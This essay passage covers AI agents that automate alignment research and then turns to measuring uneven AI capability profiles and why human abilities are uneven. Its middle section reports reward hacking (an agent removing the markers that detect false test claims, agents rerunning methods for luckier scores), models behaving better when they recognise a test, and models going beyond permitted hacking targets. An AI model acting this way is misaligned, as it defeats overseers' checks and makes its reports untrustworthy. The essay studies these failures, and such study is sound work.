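The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues also described in 2025, applies the same idea to a coding agent that edits its own program. The edits change the agent's tools and working methods, but not the weights of its language model. The software keeps an archive of earlier versions and can start new changes from any of them. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a benchmark of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers also tested two other versions, one without the archive and one in which the part that writes the edits was held fixed, and both did worse.

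In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner of agents that search for better ways to train a model. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes or stating known falsehoods under pressure, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and then trained the model on one chip for about 30 minutes. Separate software scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw. A monitor rejected any method that copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

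The score measured how much training closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. A model that went from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closed half the gap. The software combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. As a human baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

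That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would on average be about 8 points too high. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Agents that began from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests that most of the benefit came from repeated testing.

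Such agents are improving, and earlier ones already performed well. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent from five months earlier that reduced flattery and political bias more than methods that didn't adapt to results.

### Whether fast trials have sped up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a research task in which the company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was and don't represent a speedup of real training. They are better evidence of how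 the models compare.

Nothing similar has appeared for AI research as a whole. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. The percentages measure the share of work Claude led, and the pace of research could rise by much less.

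Amdahl's law explains how both sets of figures can be right. Suppose running training code takes a fifth of a research project's time. Making the code 3 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.15, and making it 52 times faster raises that factor only to 1.24. Anthropic ran into this problem in the second quarter of 2026, when its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 and human review became a bottleneck. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

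Choosing what to try next could be another bottleneck, and the ability to restore an earlier state makes it possible to test models on this. Anthropic found 129 moments in recorded work sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the record up to each moment and asked for the next step. A separate instance of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The models won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong.

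Fast trials have probably greatly sped up work with a fixed goal and a quick automatic score. They have probably sped up research as a whole much less, though nobody has measured that effect well.

### When an experiment gives the wrong answer

Chen and colleagues' agents could test hundreds of methods because each test took half an hour on one chip. Full training runs for leading models are so long and expensive that no company can afford 157 pairs of them. Developers try to predict the results of a full run by training a series of small models and extrapolating. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final training error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But a model's average error is easier to predict than whether it will acquire a particular skill. Fine-tuning experiments are even cheaper, because every trial can start from the same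 saved model.

Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The best remedy is to run the search on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. To limit the resources each trial needed, the agent could change only the data and not the training method.

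An automatic search can also raise a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal was to stop the agent from claiming to have run tests that it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking software used to detect false claims. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent ran the same method again to get a luckier score. Hidden tests and a separate evaluator make cheating harder, and retesting the winner on new questions removes most of the benefit of luck. But the agents in this study didn't try very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that try harder.

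Even an honest search can do damage that its tests are too small to detect. The best method for each of the ten behaviours lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it used only 200 instruction-following prompts, too few to reliably reject drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A larger test would have caught smaller losses but slowed the search, because the agents' software had to repeat the test for every method.

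Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic's researchers examined this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. People also behave differently when they know that someone is watching, but a psychologist can't remove that knowledge. Researchers can at least estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, provided they have found the right internal activity to suppress.

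Tests can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In September 2026, after investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond its permitted targets. Anthropic says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviours before release.

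## What an uneven capability profile is and how it is measured

A system's capability profile is the set of its results on many kinds of task. Researchers have to compare these results to find out whether software is overtaking people everywhere or only in some fields, because a single test, such as one for coding or flattery, covers only one kind of skill or behaviour. People often call the profiles of AI systems "jagged", but they use the word to mean different things.

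### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who had it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and gave better answers. On a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4, the consultants who had it were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

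Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks where AI helped and tasks where it made the work worse. Tasks that seemed equally hard to people could fall on either side. Their figures describe people working with GPT-4, which is now long out of date. The journal version, published in March 2026, still makes the comparison with "expectations based on human capabilities".

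Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the word to the models themselves. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces "jagged intelligence" to a July 2024 post by Karpathy about models that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who had worked on the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. Metz (2026) reports in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that Karpathy was judging both the successes and the failures "by human standards". He contrasted the models with people, whose abilities he described as highly correlated and growing together.

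*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses "jagged" for failures on a smaller scale, where a model answers one prompt correctly but gives a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. A model with this fault could still score 80% in every subject, so its profile across subjects would be flat.

In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, which proposes a way to quantify how much a model's capabilities differ between subjects. Their definition of this unevenness is the most exact so far.

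### A profile and its human baseline

The first step in measuring a capability profile is to choose a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest that it could cover mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the work people use AI for. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities have only ten to twenty main headings, but a high score on one of them may not mean a model is useful at work. Lists of job skills are closer to real work, but one European list has about 14,000 entries. The value of particular kinds of work also changes over time, partly because of AI.

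The next step is to choose a group of people as the baseline. It could be a sample of all adults or of experts, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

A capability profile is uneven when its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. Most people, for example, find it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people has an even profile, and so does one that is better or worse than people by the same margin at everything. A pocket calculator's profile is extremely uneven because it is far better than people at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else.

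*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) suggests using humans as the default point of comparison without assuming that human capabilities are themselves even. If bats had scientists, they might report that humans have astonishing vision and terrible biosonar.

### Calculating the jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues first convert each of the model's scores into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the human average. If *x* is the model's score on a task, μ the average human score and σ the standard deviation of human scores, then

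*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

They then clip the z-score at a limit *C*, for which they use 3 as an example. Anything above 3 becomes 3, and anything below −3 becomes −3. Without this step, one enormous score could swamp all the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across the *N* tasks:

*J* = √[ Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² / *N* ]

Here *z̄* is the average of the clipped z-scores. *J* is zero if all the scores are equal and reaches its maximum of *C* if half are at the upper limit and half at the lower.

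The worked example uses two tests and two models that Google released in 2025. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a competition paper with 15 questions for strong high-school students. The visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

| Model and task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
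|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index *J* is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap is 3.01, so *J* is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is about 1.8, so *J* is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but gained more in visual reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak, so its profile is smoother.

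Morris and colleagues offer this example as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later research. Its two baselines also don't match, because the mathematics scores come from competition entrants, whom they treat as experts, and the visual scores come from people in general. If ordinary adults averaged 1 on the mathematics paper with a standard deviation of 1.5, both models would reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would rise to 2.01 and 1.26.

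It is hard to know whether 0.91 is high without knowing how ordinary individuals would score. Morris and colleagues compare models with a group average because no single person is equally good at everything. That average has a *J* of zero by definition, but real people do not. If people's scores on the two tasks follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would have a gap at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about 0.3% would have one at least as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The newer model would then be uneven, but not strangely so.

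### Where the index gives odd answers

Changing the list of tasks can reverse which of two models is more jagged. Suppose we add a test of long-term memory to the example, and both models score at the lower limit of −3. *J* becomes 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is now more jagged because its other skills improved while its long-term memory didn't.

Repeating a task also changes the index. If a list had nine mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 each time and one visual test on which it scored −1.02, the model's index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90. Its weakness would be the same but would count for less. AI researchers have many more tests of mathematics and code than of abilities such as social skills, so an index built from whatever tests are available may make models look more even than they are.

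Clipping hides differences at the top of the scale. A system that was 4 standard deviations above people in one field and 40 above them in another would score 3 in both, so its index would be zero. Any system far enough above people in every field would also have an index of zero, however much its skills differ. Clipping is reasonable for finding out where people can still help, but it is a serious fault when the purpose is to see how evenly a very capable system has developed.

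The tests' maximum scores cause a similar problem even without clipping. A perfect score on the mathematics paper gives a z-score of 2.50, and a perfect score on the visual test gives 1.57. A system with perfect scores on both would therefore have a jaggedness index of 0.47.

Morris and colleagues call the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to something meaningful, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human scores. They also mention a method based on the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Extreme scores have little effect on this measure, but if researchers used it for the spread across tasks, those scores could have no effect at all. For example, a model that matched people on four tasks and was 50 standard deviations ahead on a fifth would have a spread of zero.

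A falling index doesn't always mean that a model has improved, either. If Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at mathematics, its profile would become smoother. Readers also need the average z-score, which rises from 0.49 to 1.38 in the example, and preferably the whole profile.

Access to tools can move a model's score from well above the human average to well below it. For example, if people doing long multiplication in their heads average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a model that scores 94% is 2.3 standard deviations above their average. With calculators, the people might average 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points, which would put the same model 2 standard deviations below their average. If the model had a calculator too, the gap might disappear.

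Morris and colleagues define their index by comparing a model without tools to people without tools, though they expect measurements of whole systems to be useful too. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and customers use them together anyway. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model can appear more intelligent when someone writes better software around it.

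*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes measuring how stable a profile is under such changes. Researchers would test a system on ten abilities, test it again after adding delays or removing supporting software, and calculate the correlation between the two profiles. A high correlation would mean that the system's strongest abilities were still its strongest. Since every score could fall by 30 points without affecting the correlation, the proposal includes a separate measure of the overall level of ability.

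### Test scores have no fixed unit

The index also assumes that a standard deviation means the same amount of ability on every task and at every level. Lewis argues that test scores don't support this, because they rank test-takers but don't reliably measure how far apart their abilities are. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

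Two imaginary models show how this affects unevenness. The first answers 40% of questions correctly on one test and 60% on another, and the second scores 75% and 90%. In percentage points, the first model is more uneven, with a gap of 20 against 15. But success can also be expressed as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The first model's odds rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25, while the second's rise from 3:1 to 9:1, a factor of 3, which makes the second model more uneven. Both scales rank the models in the same order on each test, and the data don't determine which scale is right.

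Converting the scores to z-scores doesn't solve this, because the original scale affects the average and the standard deviation. IQ scores have the same weakness. Test designers rank people by their results and fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the designers defined it that way.

The value of a given improvement also depends on the task. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, which may be useless unless it is almost perfectly reliable, whereas a system that made a scientific breakthrough only occasionally would be immensely valuable. A system with equal z-scores on these two tasks would not be equally useful at both.

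Burnell and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using ranks. They divide mental ability into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The profile records the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. Stretching part of a test's scale doesn't change that percentage, so researchers can check whether a system beats the median person on every faculty without deciding how large any gap is.

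With ranks, a system slightly better than everyone in the sample gets the same result as one vastly better, much as with clipping. Researchers who combine several tests into one memory score also still have to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. Ranks are therefore better for finding a system's weak skills than for measuring how uneven its profile is.

### Uneven skills can be perfectly correlated

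In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes jaggedness partly in terms of prediction. One human skill can often predict similar skills, she writes, but this isn't true of AI. Karpathy similarly contrasted AI with humans, whose abilities he called highly correlated. But a group of systems can have correlated abilities without having even profiles, and vice versa.

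Suppose three models take two tests marked out of 100, and people average 50 on both, with the same standard deviation. The first model scores 10 and 50, the second 20 and 60, and the third 30 and 70. The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, because each extra point on one goes with an extra point on the other, but every model scores 40 points higher on the second test than on the first. Someone who expected each model to do equally well on both tests, as people do on average, would therefore underestimate its second score by 40 points. After seeing the first two models' results, they could predict the third's second score exactly by adding 40 to its first.

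If three models score 49 and 51, 50 and 49, and 51 and 50 on two tests, each model is almost perfectly even, but the correlation between the tests is −0.5. Correlation depends on how models differ from one another, so it can't be calculated for a single model. Evenness describes one model's scores compared with a baseline.

The general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904, after noticing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers often find it with principal component analysis. They rescale each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across people or models.

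For *K* tests that all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, this dimension accounts for a share of the total variation equal to

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the general factor explains 55% of the variance in scores. For the three models with perfectly correlated scores, it explains 100%. The calculation first subtracts each test's average, 20 for one test and 60 for the other, which removes the 40-point gap between them. A strong general factor is therefore not evidence that a model's skills are even.

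Measured general ability also depends on the choice of tests. Lewis points out that adding many hard coding tests gives coding more weight in the general dimension, so a model that is good at coding will appear to have gained general ability.

### A summary or a cause

The general factor may be a summary of test scores that rise and fall together, rather than, as people often assume, something in the mind that makes a person good at tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference using thermometers and economic indices. Readings from several poor thermometers rise and fall together because the temperature causes them to. An economic index also summarises numbers that move together, but it doesn't make any company prosper.

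*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the statistical pattern psychometric *g* and its supposed cause psychological *g*. Finding psychometric *g* doesn't prove that psychological *g* exists, because other causes can produce the same correlations.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes Godfrey Thomson's 1916 proposal that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that tests are correlated because their samples overlap. If two tests each add up ten equally important and unrelated processes, and share five of them, their correlation is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if a single general ability accounted for half the variation in each test. Van der Maas and colleagues describe another possibility, in which abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason,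 and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. A simple version of their model produces exactly the same correlations as a single cause would.

If the general factor in AI systems is like temperature, developers could improve many skills by raising one thing, just as heating a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it. If it is like an economic index, they may have to improve the skills separately, since raising one company's profits raises the index without helping the other companies.

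The factor is especially hard to interpret in AI systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests, but such groups include old models that are bad at nearly everything and new ones that are good at nearly everything. Krakauer notes that this inflates the correlations. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) finds that the dominant factor in one large collection of results seems to represent model size. Size may well cause many scores to rise, but it would be a mistake to call it general intelligence, because it is a design choice that contributes to ability rather than an ability itself.

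Developers can investigate this by training one copy of a model further on mathematics and comparing its scores in other subjects with those of an unaltered copy. If its scores in law or visual reasoning also rise, the skills must share something besides the fact that newer models are better at all of them.

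## Why human abilities are uneven

Researchers use people as the baseline for AI systems, so the average human profile counts as even by definition. But human abilities are very uneven relative to how much computation each task takes. Almost everyone finds it harder to multiply 483 by 767 than to recognise a friend's face, although the multiplication takes far less computation.

In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says he thinks human abilities are uneven because people have specialised brain circuits for vision, music, language and social life, but rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition" for engineering, programming and business strategy. If he is right, people are weak in the fields that matter most to a modern economy.

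### The computation hidden in seeing

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and very little time to refine abstract reasoning.

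Seeing is hard because the image on the retina is ambiguous. A one-metre child ten metres away casts an image of the same height as a ten-metre tree a hundred metres away. Brightness is ambiguous too. If white paper reflects 80% of the light that hits it and coal reflects 5%, paper in a dim room with 100 units of light reflects 80 units, while coal in sunlight of 10,000 units reflects 500. People still see the paper as white and the coal as black, because the brain uses the surroundings to estimate the lighting.

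Moravec later estimated how much computation the retina alone does to pick out edges and movement before any signal reaches the brain. It does this for about a million patches of the image, ten times a second, and a computer would need about 100 instructions for each patch. That comes to a billion instructions a second. By comparison, multiplying 483 by 767 on paper takes nine single-digit multiplications and some additions.

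A purpose-built circuit could do those nine multiplications at once, so Bostrom's explanation works well for arithmetic. It works less well for tracing a long computer program, where each step needs the result of the one before. Bostrom notes that neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. No arrangement of neurons could get through a million sequential steps quickly.

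Practice also explains some of the difference that people attribute to evolution. A five-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has spent about 22,000 hours looking at things. An hour of arithmetic on 180 school days a year adds up to only 1,800 hours in ten years. Evolved machinery for vision depends on visual experience, since babies born with dense cataracts often have lasting sight problems if surgeons remove the cataracts too late.

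### How much of the cortex serves vision

About 25% of the human cerebral cortex analyses signals from the eyes, according to Winawer and Horiguchi (2015) in *Visual system architecture*. For monkeys, Carandini's *How Do We Look?* gives about 40%, divided into roughly 30 areas, and some estimates for macaques exceed 50%. Human visual cortex has at least five times the surface area of a macaque's and contains 4 to 6 billion neurons, but its share of the cortex is smaller because other parts have grown even more.

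No region as large as the visual cortex exists for arithmetic or programming, which supports the premise that people have much more built-in help with seeing than with either of those skills. But area is a poor measure of how well a brain does something. Hearing takes up only about 3% of a macaque's cortex, and macaques hear well. Some of the human visual cortex is also used for reading, a skill it did not evolve for.

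### Programming in the scanner

Programming is a good test of Bostrom's claim because it is far too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for it. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) reports functional MRI scans, which track blood flow, of 24 adults who knew the programming language Python and another 19 who knew ScratchJr, a language of coloured picture blocks designed for young children. The participants had to predict what short programs would do. They also solved equivalent problems written in ordinary sentences, so the researchers could separate the effort of reading code from that of carrying out the steps it described.

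Two other tasks located the relevant networks in each person's brain. Reading sentences identified the language network, and memorising the positions of squares identified the "multiple-demand system", a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task.

Code activated the multiple-demand system on both sides of the brain, and more strongly than the sentence problems did, even though the sentence problems generally took longer. For Python, 17 of the system's 20 regions showed this difference. Ivanova and colleagues found no region specialised for code. The language network responded weakly to Python, and no more strongly to ScratchJr than to meaningless words.

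This is good evidence for the "general-purpose" half of Bostrom's phrase, but the programs were short and most participants had only a few years' experience. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that specialised areas might appear in professional programmers, or might exist but be too small for the scanner to detect.

In a second study, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience while they read real and scrambled code. The areas that responded to real code overlapped most with those the same people used for formal logic, and less with those for mathematics, language or a simple task of following rules despite distractions. The programmers took longer over the scrambled code, so difficulty alone can't explain the response to real code. Software used activity in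 three of these areas to predict whether someone was reading a loop, which repeats an instruction, or a conditional, which runs an instruction only if something is true. The predictions were right 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu and Marina Bedny then scanned 22 students before and after their first Python course (*Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, 2025). Before the course, plain-English descriptions of programs activated the same reasoning network that the students later used for Python, and the activity differed between loops and conditionals.

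Bedny told Rosen (2025), in *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program*, that people might be born with the capacity to code, but the study can't establish this because its participants had been to school for many years before their first scan. Having the right circuits also doesn't make programming easy to learn. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses* cites statistics suggesting that up to half of the students who enrol in introductory programming courses drop out.

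The scans offer little support for the word "clunky" because they show where activity increases, and a region that serves many tasks might still do each of them well. *Naturalistic spatial education engages distinct neural processes* also warns that activity in multiple-demand regions may reflect difficulty or effort rather than one shared mental process.

### Mathematics and the sense of number

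Advanced mathematics seems to depend on older and more specialised circuits. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. They heard statements about mathematics or general knowledge and had four seconds to think before judging each one true, false or meaningless. The mathematicians correctly judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements. The non-mathematicians scored 37% on mathematics, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

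Algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated much the same frontal, parietal and temporal areas in the mathematicians. These included the areas that both groups used for simple sums and for recognising numerals, but almost no language areas. Infants and untrained monkeys already have a parietal circuit that responds to number. Modern mathematics may therefore extend an evolved sense of quantity, which would make it less general-purpose than Bostrom's account suggests.

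These areas overlap with the multiple-demand system, so the mathematicians might have been concentrating harder. Amalric and Dehaene tested this by comparing mathematical statements the mathematicians found easy with general statements they found hard, and the easy mathematics still produced more activity.

Scans of adult experts can't show whether arithmetic provides the foundation for advanced mathematics. Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* quotes an outside researcher's view that mathematical training may instead change how people do arithmetic. Evidence from children makes it more plausible that arithmetic is the foundation. In *Developmental Changes in Nonsymbolic and Symbolic Fractions Processing*, seven- and eight-year-olds who had not yet learned fractions compared proportions in pictures using parietal areas that older children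 also used for written fractions. The study compared different children at each age, so it did not track how individual children changed.

### How reading takes over visual cortex

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, which Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, considers too recent for the brain to have evolved a system for recognising written words. Yet every literate adult has a small region on the underside of the left visual cortex, called the visual word form area, that responds strongly to them.

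Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018, *The emergence of the visual word form*) tracked this area's development by scanning ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, starting before they learned to read. The children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies. A response to words appeared in the usual place during the first term of school. It developed in tissue that had responded weakly to tools, and the tissue kept some of that earlier preference. Responses to the other categories remained largely stable.

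Stanislas Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling holds that cultural skills take over circuits that evolved for similar functions. An early version predicted that responses to words would displace responses to faces or objects in the visual cortex. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, tested this in a randomised trial with five-year-olds. One group spent 30 hours over two weeks learning letters and their sounds, while the other practised spoken language. The two kinds of teaching changed the visual cortex differently, but stronger responses to words were not accompanied by weaker responses to faces or objects. Two weeks were too short for a clear preference for words to appear, so competition might still occur over several years.

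Old circuits can also interfere with new skills. The visual system treats mirror images as equivalent, such as a cup facing left and the same cup facing right. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* points out that readers have to overcome this to tell "b" from "d".

Reading is the clearest exception to the premise that people are clumsy at tasks evolution did not prepare them for. Most adults read a familiar word as effortlessly as they recognise a face, and can't easily help doing so. They acquired this skill through years of practice, using brain tissue that happened to suit the task.

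### Visual cortex that never receives sight

The brain's dedicated machinery is not a set of fixed modules, since visual cortex can take on other work in blind people. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age became active when they read Braille. A year later, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that blind readers made more mistakes when magnetic pulses disrupted their visual cortex. Another team described a woman, blind from birth, who could still feel the dots but could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

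Mriganka Sur and colleagues rewired newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye led to the part of the brain that relays sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The ferrets behaved as though they could see light that reached only the rewired side. However, the cells formed a less orderly map than those in normal visual cortex, so the tissue was adaptable but not completely interchangeable.

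Evolution may therefore provide mainly the wiring between regions and a tendency to learn certain things easily, while experience shapes much of the rest. In blind readers, Braille activates the same small area that print activates in sighted readers, probably because of that area's connections to language regions. Some neuroscientists doubt that such cases involve new functions. Tamar Makin and a colleague argued in 2023 that the tissue had these abilities all along. On either view, the line between a specialised circuit and a general-purpose one is less sharp than in Bostrom's description.

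### Becoming an expert at one thing

Practice can turn slow, deliberate reasoning into something closer to recognition. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. The master did no better than the beginner when the pieces were arranged at random. *Resting-State Functional Connectivity in Mathematical Expertise* summarises an account in which experts draw on long-term memory for patterns that they have learned to associate with responses.

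Brain scans show similar changes in arithmetic. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reviews research showing that people who remember the answer to a sum rely most on the angular gyrus, a parietal area, while people who work it out use a wider frontal and parietal network. Long training on an abacus makes people faster and more accurate at calculation, and *The Effects of Long-term Abacus Training on Topological Properties* reports that they rely more on visual and spatial methods and less on words.

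Programmers may develop in the same way. *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* reports that the people who were best at sorting programs into categories also had brain activity that distinguished the categories most clearly. Practice may have caused this, but people whose brains already made such distinctions may have been more likely to become good programmers.

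These gains are usually narrow. Anders Ericsson and colleagues trained a student for more than 230 hours to repeat strings of random digits. He improved from seven digits to 79, partly by treating groups of digits as running times, but could still repeat only about six letters. A person can build specialised support for a new field, but this takes a long time and helps little elsewhere, so one person is unlikely to become an expert in all of programming, structural engineering and business strategy.

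### Why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others

None of this explains why some people do better than others across many tasks. Krakauer reports that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. The psychologist John Carroll's 1993 hierarchy places this factor above broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems and using accumulated knowledge, and places those above narrow skills. General factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so for people the general factor doesn't depend much on which broad set of tests a psychologist chooses.

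Arthur Jensen, who favoured a single cause, thought it might be the speed or efficiency of a person's neurons, which would affect everything they did. In Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's version of the overlap explanation, the shared processes include holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Someone with a poor working memory would then lose points on many tests, whatever their other strengths. The imaging studies show that logic, code and memory tasks all use frontal and parietal regions. This fits Kovacs and Conway's explanation well, but it would fit equally well if the efficiency of those regions were the single cause.

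In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues looked for signs that being better at one mental skill helps people improve at another. They tested nearly 800 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started out better at either vocabulary or reasoning improved more at the other. This suggests that each ability helps the other develop, though the two could also share a cause or overlap.

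A person can lose one ability and keep others. Amalric and Dehaene cite patients who have lost most of their language but can still understand numbers and even do algebra.

### Savants

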